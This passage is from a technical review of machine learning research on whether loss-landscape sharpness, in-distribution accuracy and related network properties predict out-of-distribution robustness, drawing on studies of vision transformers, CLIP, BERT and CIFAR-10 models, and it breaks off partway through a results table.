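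A classifier's confidence also affects its sharpness. The network gives each class a score and picks the highest. Once it labels every training image correctly, doubling all the scores changes no labels but lowers both the loss and the adaptive sharpness. Dividing the scores for each image by their standard deviation across the classes prevents this. Andriushchenko and colleagues computed sharpness with and without this normalisation, and the choice often changes the sign of the correlation between sharpness and generalisation.

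They compared only networks with the same architecture and training set, because the geometric argument for flatness concerns different points on one loss landscape. This is an easier test than the one by Jiang and colleagues, which mixed depths and widths. They tested a strong hypothesis, that sharpness correlates highly with test error, and a weak one, that the flattest models generalise well even if some sharp ones do too.

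### Results for six pools of models

The table gives Kendall's τ between worst-case adaptive sharpness and test error, so a positive value means flatter models did better. Using the generalisation gap instead of test error changed the ImageNet results only slightly. With 50 to 72 models, τ between two unrelated quantities would have a standard deviation of about 0.1, so values between −0.2 and 0.2 are little evidence of a relationship.

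| Models | ID, normalised | OOD, normalised | ID, unnormalised | OOD, unnormalised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 56 vision transformers, ImageNet only | 0.08 | −0.07 to 0.09 | −0.42 | −0.45 to −0.27 |
| 54 vision transformers, larger pretraining set | −0.48 | −0.51 to −0.33 | −0.10 | −0.07 to 0.11 |
| 72 CLIP models | 0.04 | −0.47 to −0.28 | 0.20 | −0.58 to −0.18 |
| 50 BERT models | 0.04 | −0.21 to −0.09 | 0.04 | −0.24 to −0.07 |
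| ResNet-18s on CIFAR-10 | 0.30 | 0.18 | −0.36 | −0.42 |
| Vision transformers on CIFAR-10 | −0.20 | −0.23 | −0.68 | −0.63 |

For the first three pools, the OOD range covers ImageNet-Sketch, ImageNet-R (paintings, cartoons and other renditions), ImageNet-A (photographs chosen because they fool classifiers) and ObjectNet (household objects in unusual positions). It leaves out ImageNetV2, where the results are closer to those on ImageNet.

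A vision transformer cuts an image into patches and processes them with the architecture that language models use. The 56 vision transformers trained on ImageNet differ in data augmentation, weight decay, learning rate and whether training switched off random units and layers. Their test errors range from 21.8% to 37.2%, but normalised worst-case sharpness explains almost none of this variation. It mainly separates the networks trained with random units and layers switched off from the others, and neither group has consistently lower error. Without normalisation, the flattest networks tend to have the highest error on both ID and OOD data.

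Average-case sharpness with normalisation did much better, with a τ of 0.46 on ImageNet, close to the 0.484 that magnitude-aware sharpness reached in the sweep by Jiang and colleagues. At the same radius, its τ is between 0.31 and 0.42 on the four OOD datasets, so for this measure and pool, flatness tracks OOD error almost as well as ID error. But its τ is −0.11 on ImageNet and between −0.11 and −0.06 on the OOD data for the 54 transformers with the same architecture that were first trained on ImageNet-21k, a larger image collection. It was also one of four versions that Andriushchenko and colleagues tried, each at three radii, and the theory of flat minima gave no reason in advance to prefer it.

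CLIP is a vision-language model trained on a very large set of captioned images. The CLIP pool consists of the original model and 71 copies that another group fine-tuned on ImageNet, each with randomly chosen training settings. On ImageNet, sharpness and error are almost unrelated. On most of the OOD data, flatter models do worse, which is the opposite of what the geometric argument implies. The strongest correlation is −0.67, for unnormalised average-case sharpness on ImageNet-A. Picking the sharper of two models there would therefore find the better one more than 80% of the time, which is more often than picking the flatter one did in the sweep by Jiang and colleagues. But the direction depends on how sharpness is measured, since normalised average-case sharpness at the largest radius has correlations of 0.26 on ImageNet-R and 0.23 on ImageNet-A.

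*In Search of the Successful Interpolation* (2024) also found that flatter fine-tuned CLIP models do worse on OOD data. It then studied networks whose weights lie on the line between the original CLIP model and a fine-tuned one. For these intermediate models, the sharpness of individual layers tracked OOD performance, but the sharpness of the whole network did not.

The weak ID results may also depend on the measure. *Rényi Sharpness* (2025) proposes a new measure and reports that it correlates strongly with the generalisation gap on ImageNet, both for the same 56 transformers and for fine-tuned CLIP models. As the CLIP results show, a measure that correlates with generalisation on ImageNet could still fail to do so on sketches or ObjectNet.

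Fifty models based on BERT, an early language transformer, were trained on the MNLI dataset to judge whether one sentence follows from another. They differed only in random seed, which set the starting weights of the final classifier and the order of the training examples. Their accuracy on new MNLI examples is nearly the same, so sharpness has little in-distribution variation to explain. The out-of-distribution test, HANS, contains sentence pairs for which shortcuts such as word overlap give the wrong answer. On one part of HANS, the models' accuracy ranges from 5% to 55%.

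Worst-case sharpness barely correlates with this large variation. Average-case sharpness correlates more strongly, but again in the unexpected direction, with a τ as low as −0.58 on the word-overlap examples. On those examples, τ was negative for all twelve combinations of version and radius, though several values are too close to zero to distinguish from chance.

**Small networks on CIFAR-10.** The large models differ from those in earlier sweeps in ways that might explain the poor results: many are transformers, their datasets are bigger, and they did not always reach near-zero training error. Andriushchenko and colleagues therefore trained 200 ResNet-18s and 200 small vision transformers on CIFAR-10 and kept those with at most 1% training error. They varied the learning rate, data augmentation, mixup (training on blends of two images) and the strength of sharpness-aware training, which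 explicitly seeks flat minima. The out-of-distribution data were corrupted CIFAR-10 test images.

For the ResNets, sharpness correlates strongly with ID error among networks that share a recipe, meaning the same augmentation and mixup settings. The relationship does not hold across recipes, which is why the table shows correlations of only 0.30 with normalisation and −0.36 without. On corrupted images the relationship is weaker still, and results from different recipes intermingle. The within-recipe correlation fits the earlier sweep by Jiang and colleagues, which excluded augmentation and so stayed within what would be a single recipe here. For the transformers, sharpness is mostly uninformative even within a recipe, and networks whose sharpness differs by a factor of ten can have the same test error.

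Adaptive sharpness removes the rescaling problem, but over the whole ResNet pool it did no better than unscaled sharpness. Its in-distribution correlations ranged from −0.53 to 0.30, while those for unscaled sharpness were between 0.14 and 0.30. Adaptive sharpness did better only among models trained with the same recipe.

Mason-Williams and colleagues compared recipes more cleanly, because their networks shared starting weights and data order. Data augmentation raised the accuracy of a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 from 72.0% to 88.6%, and on corrupted images from 58.6% to 68.8%. The Fisher-Rao norm, a sharpness measure that resists rescaling, rose from 0.03 to 3.94. Weight decay doubled the norm but left both accuracies almost unchanged. Some of the increase under augmentation may reflect differences in confidence, because the norm shrinks as a network fits its training data more closely. The networks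 trained without augmentation fitted every training image, those trained with it fitted about 99%, and the comparison did not normalise the scores.

### Learning rate as a common cause

Andriushchenko and colleagues propose that sharpness mostly reflects the learning rate. In the CLIP pool, and within each recipe on CIFAR-10, networks trained with higher learning rates were flatter. Whether flatter networks perform better then depends on how a high learning rate affects performance in that setting.

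When a network is trained from random weights, a high learning rate often makes it flatter and improves generalisation, so flatter networks tend to have lower error. When CLIP is fine-tuned on ImageNet, a high learning rate also makes the model flatter, but less robust. CLIP originally learned its features from far more varied data than ImageNet, and they hold up well under distribution shift. A low learning rate mostly preserves these features, while a high one overwrites them, which hardly affects ImageNet accuracy but lowers accuracy on OOD data. Flatness would therefore correlate with lower robustness even if flatness itself did no harm.

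This account also weakens some of the earlier evidence for flatness. The learning rate, batch size and momentum all affect the amount of noise in training, as does weight decay in networks with normalisation layers. A sweep that varies several of these settings may therefore largely repeat one test of flatness rather than provide several independent tests.

*Where Do Large Learning Rates Lead Us?* (2024) offers some evidence that sharpness tracks generalisation on in-distribution data. Among fine-tuning runs from the same pretrained checkpoint, sharper solutions had higher test error. But sharpness was misleading when comparing runs from checkpoints trained with different learning rates, because those runs could differ in sharpness by almost a factor of two and still have similar test error.

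The learning rate cannot be the whole explanation, though, because it was the same for every BERT model and sharper models still tended to do better on the word-overlap examples. For CLIP, the explanation remains a hypothesis, because none of these studies held the learning rate fixed and varied sharpness alone. Andriushchenko and colleagues also show on a simplified linear network that the data determine which version of sharpness predicts test error.

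### Few tests on large language models

Few studies have made this comparison on large language models. *Efficiently Seeking Flat Minima for Better Generalization in Fine-Tuning Large Language Models* (2025) notes that researchers have barely discussed the correlation between sharpness and generalisation even for LoRA, a common fine-tuning method that trains a small number of added weights.

The closest recent test is *Post-Training Science for Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026), which fine-tuned language models on particular tasks and measured sharpness by the trace of the Hessian. It scored the models on those tasks and on IFEval, a benchmark of following explicit instructions. Among checkpoints from runs of different lengths, sharper models scored higher on the task they had trained on (a correlation of 0.34) but lower on IFEval (−0.19, with the loss held fixed). Changing the optimiser gave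 a clearer result, with a correlation of −0.71 between the trace and IFEval over eight checkpoints. Muon produced flatter models with higher IFEval scores than AdamW on all four datasets.

Here flatter models tend to perform better away from the training task and worse on it, the reverse of the CLIP result. Both findings could arise if OOD performance depends on how much of the pretrained model's ability is kept during fine-tuning, and if sharpness rises or falls depending on which training setting causes the loss. The language-model evidence is thin, however. A rank correlation of 0.71 over eight checkpoints just misses the usual 5% significance threshold, and IFEval tests a different ability from the fine-tuning task, so it measures forgetting more than robustness to a shift in the same task.

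### Sharpness compared with other predictors under shift

In *An Empirical Investigation of Domain Generalization with Empirical Risk Minimizers*, Vedantam, Lopez-Paz and Schwab (2021) compared many measures as predictors of out-of-distribution (OOD) error, so a weak correlation for one measure can be judged against the others. They trained about 12,000 image classifiers on three datasets, each divided into several domains. RotatedMNIST has handwritten digits at different angles, PACS has photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches, and VLCS has photographs from four collections. They trained each network in the ordinary way on some domains and held out the others for testing. For every choice of training domains, they drew 100 random combinations of settings such as learning rate, batch size and weight decay.

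The table shows Spearman's rank correlation with OOD error for each measure, both alone and combined with ID error in a linear formula. The formula is the same for all datasets and domains.

| Measure | Alone | With ID error |
|---|---|---|
| Entropy on OOD images (how unsure the predictions are) | 0.734 | 0.777 |
| ID error | 0.712 | – |
| Entropy on training images | 0.598 | 0.712 |
| Fisher alignment (whether the same weights matter on both domains) | 0.441 | 0.092 |
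| Jacobian norm (how strongly outputs react to small input changes) | 0.420 | 0.762 |
| Path norm | 0.390 | 0.699 |
| Sharpness | 0.117 | 0.710 |

Sharpness is among the weakest predictors of OOD error and adds no predictive information beyond ID error. The direction of its correlation with OOD error is unclear, because Vedantam and colleagues flipped the sign of measures where necessary to make the correlations positive. They don't report how sharpness correlates with ID error, so their result covers only OOD error.

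Their main target was a classical theory of learning across domains, which bounds the OOD error by a sum of three terms:

OOD error ≤ ID error + divergence + λ

The divergence measures how easily a classifier can tell the two domains apart, and λ is the combined error of the best single classifier for both. In the trained networks λ was small, as the theory assumes, but the divergence was large and the bound was loose. The divergence alone had a correlation of only about 0.15 with OOD error, because domains can be easy to tell apart even when one classifier works well on both. For example, the training points might lie on the left of a plane and the OOD points on the right, with one class above a horizontal line and the other below it in both domains. A vertical line separates the domains perfectly, so the divergence is high, yet a classifier that learned the horizontal line makes no errors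 in either domain.

The performance of the more successful measures varies by dataset. The Jacobian norm has a correlation of 0.83 on RotatedMNIST but about zero on PACS and VLCS. Entropy on OOD images scores higher than ID error on RotatedMNIST (0.853 against 0.744) but lower on PACS and VLCS. It also requires images from the new domain, so it is not a shift-independent measure. Entropy on the training images needs no such data, but its score is probably due to its correlation with ID error (0.857 on RotatedMNIST).

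## In-distribution accuracy as a single predictor of robustness

In-distribution (ID) accuracy is the strongest candidate for a single predictor of robustness. In the comparison by Vedantam and colleagues, ID error predicted out-of-distribution (OOD) error far better than sharpness did. On some shifts, ID accuracy predicts OOD accuracy almost perfectly, but on others it has almost no predictive value, and on a few, models with higher ID accuracy have lower OOD accuracy.

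### Predicting OOD accuracy from a line

If one plots OOD accuracy against ID accuracy, with one point per model, the points often lie close to a slightly bent curve. The bend arises partly because accuracy cannot exceed 100%, so equal gains in percentage points are not equally hard. The probit transform, Φ⁻¹, stretches the scale near its ends. It converts an accuracy into the number of standard deviations below which that share of a normal distribution lies, so 50% becomes 0, 84.1% becomes 1 and 97.7% becomes 2. On this scale the curve is often a straight line:

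Φ⁻¹(acc_OOD) = m · Φ⁻¹(acc_ID) + c

Two of the networks that Recht and colleagues tested are enough to fit the line and predict the accuracy of a third. AlexNet scores 56.5% on ImageNet and 44.0% on ImageNetV2, which the transform converts to 0.164 and −0.151. ResNet-152 scores 78.3% and 67.0%, which become 0.782 and 0.440. The line through both points has m = 0.955 and c = −0.307. EfficientNet-L2, trained with 300 million extra images, scores 88.32% on ImageNet, which becomes 1.191. The line gives 0.955 × 1.191 − 0.307 = 0.830, which corresponds to a predicted ImageNetV2 accuracy of 79.7%.

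Taori and colleagues also predict 79.7%, using 78 standard models and the logit, a similar transform. The network's accuracy is 80.8%, so its effective robustness is 1.1 points. The line that Recht and colleagues fitted to untransformed accuracies predicts 77.8%, which would raise the effective robustness to 3.0 points. For very accurate models, the choice of scale can change the estimate by more than the effective robustness itself.

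*Accuracy on the Line* (Miller, Taori and colleagues, 2021) looked for such lines across more than 3,000 trained models, from nearest-neighbour classifiers and random forests to vision transformers. The table gives some of its fits on the probit scale.

| Training data | Shifted test data | Models | R-squared |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10.2, a newly collected copy | 1,060 | 0.997 |
| CIFAR-10 | CINIC-10, ImageNet pictures of the same ten classes | 949 | 0.991 |
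| CIFAR-10 | The CIFAR-10 test images with artificial fog | 790 | 0.990 |
| ImageNet | ImageNetV2 | 219 | 0.996 |
| FMoW, satellite images from 2002–2013 | Images from 2016–2018, scored on the worst region | 162 | 0.984 |
| iWildCam, wildlife photographs | Cameras in new places, pretrained models | 66 | 0.881 |
| iWildCam, wildlife photographs | Cameras in new places, models trained from scratch | 63 | 0.536 |

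Changes in training mostly moved models along the line relating in-distribution to out-of-distribution accuracy. On CIFAR-10.2, the fit kept an R-squared of 0.99 when Miller and colleagues varied model size, regularisation and optimiser, when they tested networks after every pass through the data, and when they trained on as little as 1% of the images. Nearest-neighbour classifiers fell on the same line as deep networks, with lower accuracy on both distributions.

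### Why a line appears, and what bends it

Miller and colleagues explain the line with a simplified model. There are two classes, y = 1 and y = −1, and the examples of each scatter around the point yμ with the same spread σ in all d directions. A linear classifier with weight vector θ, of length 1, predicts the sign of θ·x. Its accuracy satisfies

Φ⁻¹(acc_ID) = θ·μ / σ

The shift multiplies μ by α, moves it a distance β in a random direction Δ, and multiplies the spread by γ. Substituting these values gives

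Φ⁻¹(acc_OOD) = (α/γ) · Φ⁻¹(acc_ID) + (β/γσ) · θ·Δ

The first term is a straight line with slope α/γ. The second varies between classifiers but shrinks in proportion to 1/√d, because a random direction in a high-dimensional space is almost perpendicular to any fixed one. With α = 0.7 and γ = 1, a classifier with 90% ID accuracy has an OOD accuracy of about 81.5%, and one with 99% has about 94.8%.

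The derivation also indicates when the line should fail. An attacker who knows θ can choose Δ to hurt that particular classifier, so the second term is no longer small. Pretraining on other data can give a model information about Δ, which would put it above the line. The line also fails if the shift changes the shape of the scatter, not just its size.

Miller and colleagues tested the last of these. Ordinary Gaussian noise on CIFAR-10 images gives one of the worst fits in their study, with an R-squared of 0.44. Such noise is equally strong in every direction, while real images vary far more in some directions than in others. When they used noise of similar strength but with the same covariance as the images, R-squared rose to 0.93. This is better evidence for the theory than more good fits would be, because the experiment changed only the noise's covariance, which should matter if the theory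 is right.

Other exceptions are harder to derive from the theory. Models trained on Camelyon17 detect tumours in tissue images, and the shifted images come from a new hospital with different staining and imaging. Models with 95% ID accuracy score anywhere from about 50%, which is chance, to 95% on the new hospital's images. Averaging over ten training runs does not remove the variation.

ImageNet-A departs from the linear trend for a different reason. Its makers kept only photographs that a ResNet-50 had misclassified, which produces a sharp bend in the trend at ResNet-50's accuracy. Taori and colleagues found that less accurate networks score close to chance on ImageNet-A, while above ResNet-50's level each extra percentage point on ImageNet comes with at least eight on ImageNet-A.

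### A wider range of shifts

Most of the tight fits between ID and OOD accuracy come from a few families of datasets. In *Assaying Out-Of-Distribution Generalization in Transfer Learning*, Wenzel, Dittadi and colleagues (2022) used a wider range. They fine-tuned more than 31,000 networks on 36 datasets, starting from nine architectures pretrained on ImageNet and varying the learning rate, training length, augmentation and number of examples. The datasets form ten tasks, each with shared labels, which gave 172 pairs of one ID and one OOD dataset. The relationship between the two accuracies depended mainly on the task.

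| Pattern | Where it appeared |
|---|---|
| OOD accuracy rises with ID accuracy | OfficeHome and DomainNet (photographs, clip art and other styles), FMoW, iWildCam, RxRx1 (cell images), some pairs in PACS and VLCS |
| Nearly equal ID accuracy, very different OOD accuracy | SVIRO (simulated car interiors), Camelyon17, other pairs in PACS and VLCS |
| Very low OOD accuracy at every level of ID accuracy | Some pairs in Terra Incognita (wildlife cameras) |
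| No clear relationship | Other pairs in Terra Incognita |

To compare predictors, Wenzel and colleagues computed each one's Spearman correlation with OOD error for each pair and averaged the results, giving each task equal weight. ID error had the highest average correlation, 0.49, of the measures that need only ID data. Error on artificially corrupted ID images reached 0.44, but almost entirely because it tracks ID error. After they removed the part of OOD error that a linear fit on ID error accounts for, the correlation between corrupted-image error and the remainder was 0.01. Adversarial error, the error on images altered to make the network misclassify them, also added little or nothing beyond ID error.

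Calibration did not predict OOD accuracy in general. Better calibration was strongly associated with higher OOD accuracy on Terra Incognita but lower OOD accuracy on FMoW. Only accuracy on other shifted datasets from the same task clearly predicted OOD accuracy better than ID accuracy did. Measuring this requires labelled data from outside the training distribution, so it is not a shift-independent measure.

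An average correlation of 0.49 is modest. Treated as a single correlation between normally distributed quantities, it corresponds to a Kendall's τ of about 0.34, which means that about two in three pairs of models are in the right order. In the sweep by Jiang and colleagues, magnitude-aware sharpness had a τ of 0.484 with the generalisation gap. The pools of models and the outcomes are too different to compare these figures directly, but the best single predictor of OOD accuracy is not obviously better or worse than the best-known predictor of ID generalisation. The spread does differ, because the OOD figure averages near-perfect relationships with absent ones.

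Averaging accuracies across tasks before comparing models hides this spread. Wenzel and colleagues also report each architecture's mean error over all the tasks. The best, DeiT, has an error of 10.1% ID and 36.4% OOD, and the worst, DenseNet-169, has 14.5% and 44.3%. None of the nine architectures has a lower mean ID error than another but a higher mean OOD error. Someone who saw only these averages would conclude that ID accuracy is enough to predict OOD accuracy, although it barely helps on Camelyon17 or Terra Incognita.

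### When more accurate models do worse

Wenzel and colleagues never saw OOD accuracy fall systematically as ID accuracy rose, and they advise improving ID accuracy as the main route to robustness. This advice can fail. Suppose an animal's shape correctly identifies it in 80% of both ID and OOD images, while the background matches the animal in 90% of ID images but only 30% of OOD images. A model that relies only on shape gets 80% on both. One that relies only on background gets 90% ID and 30% OOD, and one that uses the background for a random half of the images and shape for the rest gets 85% and 55%. Among these models, OOD accuracy falls by five points for each point of ID accuracy gained. If all the models ignored the background and differed only in how well they recognised shapes, the two accuracies would rise together.

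Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022), in *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, prove a version of this for linear regression, where adding a feature that misleads on OOD data lowers ID loss and raises OOD loss. They argue that earlier studies missed real cases because of the models used in those studies. Their main experiment uses Camelyon17, one of the datasets on which Wenzel and colleagues had found widely varying OOD accuracy at nearly equal ID accuracy. They retrained only the last layer of ten pretrained networks, using ten random seeds for each network and one to ten passes through the data for each seed, which gave 1,000 classifiers.

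For nearly every pretrained network, classifiers with higher ID accuracy had lower OOD accuracy, depending on how long they had trained. The differences in ID accuracy were small, and some of the patterns are visible only in enlarged plots. When Teney and colleagues kept only the classifiers trained for ten passes and plotted all ten networks together, the trade-off disappeared and the plot showed the vertical band that Wenzel's group had reported.

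Teney and colleagues then trained sets of 24 classifiers, penalising those in each set for relying on the same features. These classifiers covered a much wider range of accuracies, and OOD accuracy first rose with ID accuracy and then fell. The paper also reports inverse relationships between ID and OOD accuracy, to varying degrees, on four of five further datasets using only standard methods. The pattern is therefore not limited to models trained with the penalty, which one could object nobody would otherwise train. On Waterbirds, where the background is a misleading clue to the kind of bird, the checkpoint with the best ID accuracy is often not the one with the best OOD accuracy.

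They suggest that the pattern depends on the size of the shift, with a rising line for small shifts and a falling line for larger ones, which make more features misleading. Wenzel and colleagues' data give this little support. The correlation between ID and OOD error did not clearly depend on a task's difficulty, which they measured by its average loss of accuracy. The background example suggests a narrower condition: some feature has to help on ID data and mislead on OOD data, and the models in the pool have to differ in how much they use it.

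Noisy labels can create the same problem (Sanyal, Hu and colleagues, 2024, *Accuracy on the wrong line*). Large networks can fit even wrongly labelled training examples. The features that determine the true class cannot account for a wrong label, so the network has to use irrelevant details, which the paper calls nuisance features. These may do little harm on ID data, but a shift can push many of them in the same harmful direction at once.

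Their theorem describes this for a linear classifier whose useful features are unaffected by the shift. Suppose the classifier gives each of k nuisance features a weight of size 0.1, and its score for a positive example is at most 1. Suppose also that the shift moves each nuisance feature in the harmful direction by one unit on average, with a random spread of one unit. The shift then lowers the score by 0.1k on average, while the random variation in that drop grows only with the square root of k. The theorem guarantees that at least 15% of shifted copies of a positively classified example are misclassified when k is 12, and at least 92% when k is 20. More training data can make this worse, because at a fixed noise rate it includes more wrong labels to memorise. In a linear simulation, larger training sets always raised ID accuracy, but they lowered OOD accuracy when some labels were wrong.

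Sanyal and colleagues fine-tuned more than 400 networks to check the conditions separately on a version of FMoW in which the region of the world correlates with the label.

| Labels | Fit to the training data | ID and OOD accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | Complete | Rise together |
| Half subject to noise | Complete | Move in opposite directions |
| Half subject to noise | Incomplete | Rise together, but less closely |

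The relationship between in-distribution and out-of-distribution accuracy therefore became negative only when a misleading correlation was combined with both label noise and memorisation. The noise level here is extreme, though. On coloured handwritten digits, where colour is the misleading clue, the relationship stayed positive at the two lower noise levels and became negative at the two higher ones. Stopping training early is an easy precaution in either case.

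### Good fits that mislead

R-squared can also be high when ID accuracy gives no useful information. In *Data Curation Matters*, Mattioli, Ait-Hadichou and colleagues (2025) studied models that predict from census records whether a US adult earns more than $50,000 a year. The ID and OOD data came from different states. They trained the same kinds of model on the raw table and on text embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a language model produces from a written version of each record. Many of the models trained on embeddings gave the same answer for everyone.

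A collapsed model gives everyone the same answer, so its accuracy is the share of people for whom that answer is right. Suppose 60% of people in the ID state and 90% in the OOD state earn less than the threshold. Every model that always answers "less" then scores exactly 60% ID and 90% OOD. Suppose there are as many working models, and that they cluster around 80% ID and 75% OOD, with a standard deviation of one point on each and no relationship between the two. A line fitted to all the models has an R-squared of about 0.99, although ID accuracy does not help to choose between two working models. The line also slopes downwards, which R-squared does not show. Mattioli and colleagues therefore count the collapsed models and also plot F1 scores averaged over the two classes, which are lower for a model that ignores one class.

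The same arithmetic applies, less strongly, to any pool with a wide range of accuracies. A line that runs from nearest-neighbour classifiers to modern networks can have an R-squared of 0.99 largely because its ends are far apart. This does not undermine the ImageNetV2 result, because the deviations there are small. Taori and colleagues found that no network more accurate than ResNet-50 was more than 2.1 points above the line. But someone choosing among the best few models needs to know how large the deviations are, and R-squared alone does not show this.

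### Models above the line

Taori and colleagues tested 204 ImageNet models and found that most techniques meant to improve robustness gave little or no effective robustness on natural distribution shifts. The main exception was training on more data. A ResNet-152 trained on 11,000 ImageNet classes instead of 1,000 scored 2.1 points higher on ImageNetV2 than its ImageNet accuracy predicted, and some models trained on extra data scored up to 29.1 points higher than predicted on ImageNet-R.

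The amount of data does not explain this. A ResNet-101 trained on 300 million images was 0.2 points below the ImageNetV2 line. When Taori and colleagues trained on random subsets of ImageNet, from a half down to one thirty-second of the data, accuracy fell but effective robustness did not change. Removing classes did not change effective robustness either. More data of the same kind seems to move a model along the line, though a different kind of data can move it above the line.

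CLIP is the best-known model above the line. It can classify images without any training on the task by comparing each image with a written description of every class. Miller and colleagues tested two CLIP models this way on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-10.2 and found them slightly above the ordinary line. Networks trained on ImageNet and applied to CIFAR-10 without further training were higher still, so a model can leave the line without being trained on captions. Fine-tuning the ImageNet networks on CIFAR-10 put them back on the line, which fits what Andriushchenko and colleagues suggest, that fine-tuning can overwrite robust features.

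CLIP differs from ordinary classifiers in its images, its captions and its training objective, and any of these could be the source of its robustness. Fang, Ilharco and colleagues examined the question in *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training* (2022). Teney and colleagues summarise the result as showing that CLIP's robustness depends on the distribution of its training data, not the quantity. This agrees with the ImageNet experiments, where adding images or classes from the same source made no difference.

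If the data account for CLIP's robustness, CLIP may be above the line because the test images resemble its training data, rather than because it performs better on unfamiliar data. Effective robustness uses ImageNet accuracy as the ID accuracy of every model, but CLIP was trained on a different distribution, and drawings may not be OOD for it. Taori and colleagues raise the same doubt about networks trained on a billion Instagram images, because they did not know how many of those images were paintings or cartoons. Separating the two explanations requires comparing models that share a training distribution, or at least accounting for differences in their training data.

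### Explanation or general competence

On shifts where models' ID and OOD accuracies fall close to a line, ID accuracy explains OOD accuracy in the weakest sense, by ranking the models. It can't by itself predict how much accuracy a model will lose on a new shift, because the line's slope and intercept differ between shifts and have to be estimated from other models' results on the shifted data. *Agreement-on-the-Line* (2022) reports a similar line for how often two models agree, which can be measured without labels.

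ID accuracy fits the causal sense badly. Miller and colleagues point out that making a model worse can move it off the line. One classifier in their simplified theory has 99% ID and 94.8% OOD accuracy. Replacing its answers with coin flips on a random half of the images lowers these to 74.5% and 72.4%. The line predicts only 67.8% OOD accuracy at that ID accuracy, so the classifier now has an effective robustness of 4.6 points. Two models with the same ID accuracy can thus differ in OOD accuracy because they reached that ID accuracy in different ways. In the theory, both accuracies depend on how well the classifier's weights line up with the true difference between the classes, so ID accuracy measures that alignment and does not cause OOD accuracy.

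ID accuracy is also what research on ID generalisation tries to explain. Dziugaite and colleagues considered held-out accuracy a nearly empty theory of ID performance. Explaining robustness by ID accuracy has much the same problem, because it leaves open what made the models accurate in the first place.

When models' ID and OOD accuracies fall close to a line, any property that ranks the models well by ID accuracy must rank them nearly as well by OOD accuracy. If flatness explained ID accuracy in some pool of ImageNet models, for example, it would also explain their ImageNetV2 accuracy. The contrast between ID and OOD data can therefore only concern shifts where the accuracies don't fall close to a line, or the part of OOD accuracy that ID accuracy doesn't predict.

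That remainder does not look like a single quantity. Wenzel and colleagues searched for a few factors underlying all their measures and found one that accounted for much of both ID and OOD error, and a second that appeared only in the OOD measures. Effective robustness on one shift also poorly predicts effective robustness on another. Among the models Taori and colleagues tested that used robustness techniques or extra data, effective robustness on ImageNetV2 had a correlation of only 0.24 with effective robustness on corrupted images and −0.05 with effective robustness to adversarial attacks.

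## Many properties tested against many shifts

Some other property of the network might predict OOD accuracy where ID accuracy does not. Fridovich-Keil and colleagues tested eight candidates on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, and found that the best predictor changes with the shift and with the set of networks. Gavrikov and Keuper reached a similar conclusion with different properties and a single architecture. However, one of the eight properties predicts OOD accuracy fairly well on nearly every ImageNet shift, so whether one property is enough depends largely on whether it has to be the best predictor everywhere or only a good one.

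### Frequency, amplitude and phase

Several of the eight properties rely on the Fourier transform, which rewrites an image as a sum of waves. Each wave is a pattern of light and dark stripes. Along a single row of pixels, with position x running from 0 to 1, one wave has the form

A cos(2πfx + φ)

The frequency f is the number of bright stripes across the row, the amplitude A is the contrast between bright and dark, and the phase φ determines where the stripes lie. Lowering A from 0.3 to 0.1 fades the stripes but leaves them in place. Adding half a cycle to φ swaps the bright and dark stripes without changing their contrast. Low frequencies make up the broad areas of light and colour in an image, and high frequencies make up speckled noise and fine detail such as fur.

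Edges appear where many waves line up, so the phases hold most of the information about what an image shows. A photo of a golden retriever still looks like a retriever when its waves take on the amplitudes from a photo of a bus, though the contrast and colours look odd. Replacing the phases instead makes the retriever unrecognisable much sooner. A network that recognises objects as people do should therefore be robust to changes in amplitude.

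### Eight properties of a network

To measure this, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues build a path of 100 images that starts at one test image and moves towards another. On an amplitude path, every image keeps the phases of the starting image, and its amplitudes are

(1 − λ)a₀ + λa₁

where a₀ and a₁ are the amplitudes of the two images and λ rises from 0 to 1 in equal steps. A phase path does the reverse, keeping the amplitudes and moving the phases. The network classifies each image on the path, and two scores summarise its predictions:

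- **High-frequency fraction** treats the predicted probabilities along the path as a signal, and is the share of that signal that changes rapidly from image to image. It is low if the probability of "retriever" slides smoothly from 0.9 to 0.6, and high if it keeps jumping between 0.9 and 0.3. "Frequency" here refers to the predictions along the path, not to detail in the image.
- **Consistent distance** is the position of the first image that gets a different label from the starting image. If the network first stops answering "retriever" at the 62nd image, the consistent distance is 62.

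Two scores on two kinds of path give four properties. Two more are the high-frequency fraction on paths that blend the pixels of two images, measured once for images from the same class and once for images from different classes. The seventh is the Jacobian norm, the sensitivity to small input changes that Vedantam and colleagues also tested, and the eighth is ID accuracy. All eight are shift-independent, because they require only the network and ordinary test images. The scores are averages over 5,000 paths on CIFAR-10 and 7,000 on ImageNet.

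Fridovich-Keil and colleagues expected robust networks to have a low high-frequency fraction and a high consistent distance. This makes sense for amplitude paths but is less obvious for phase paths, because a good classifier should change its answer once the retriever is no longer visible. Earlier work had in fact found that networks with a higher high-frequency fraction on pixel paths between different classes generalised better on ID data.

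### The networks

The CIFAR-10 pool consists of networks of three architectures that were pruned by deleting between 50% and 95% of their weights. Pruning matters because some pruned networks are more accurate on corrupted images than the full networks. Traditional methods delete the smallest weights during or after training. Rewinding methods delete some weights, reset the remaining weights or the learning rate to an earlier value, train again and repeat. Initialisation lottery ticket methods search a randomly initialised network for a part that classifies well without training. Fridovich-Keil and colleagues trained networks of all three pruning types on ordinary images, on images with added Gaussian noise, and with AugMix, which blends several altered copies of an image.

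They released the networks, with the value of each property, under the name RobustNets, so that other researchers can test new properties on the same networks. For each kind of pruning or augmentation, they fitted one line per architecture and averaged the three R-squared values. Some of these lines were fitted to few networks. The rewinding methods, for example, provide about ten per architecture, and with ten points, two unrelated quantities have an average R-squared of 0.11 by chance.

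The ImageNet pool has 28 standard networks, five networks from a leaderboard for accuracy on corrupted images, and 33 CLIP models. The CLIP models come from only three architectures. For each architecture, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues averaged the weights of the original CLIP model and a copy fine-tuned on ImageNet, in different proportions. The averaged models can keep much of the fine-tuned copy's ImageNet accuracy and much of the original's effective robustness.

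### The best predictor on ImageNet

The table gives R-squared values for OOD accuracy. "Others" are the 33 non-CLIP models, and the last column pools all 66 models.

| Shift | Others: ID accuracy | Others: amplitude distance | Others: between-class pixels | CLIP: ID accuracy | CLIP: amplitude distance | CLIP: phase fraction | All: amplitude distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNetV2 | 1.00 | 0.67 | 0.73 | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.71 | 0.87 |
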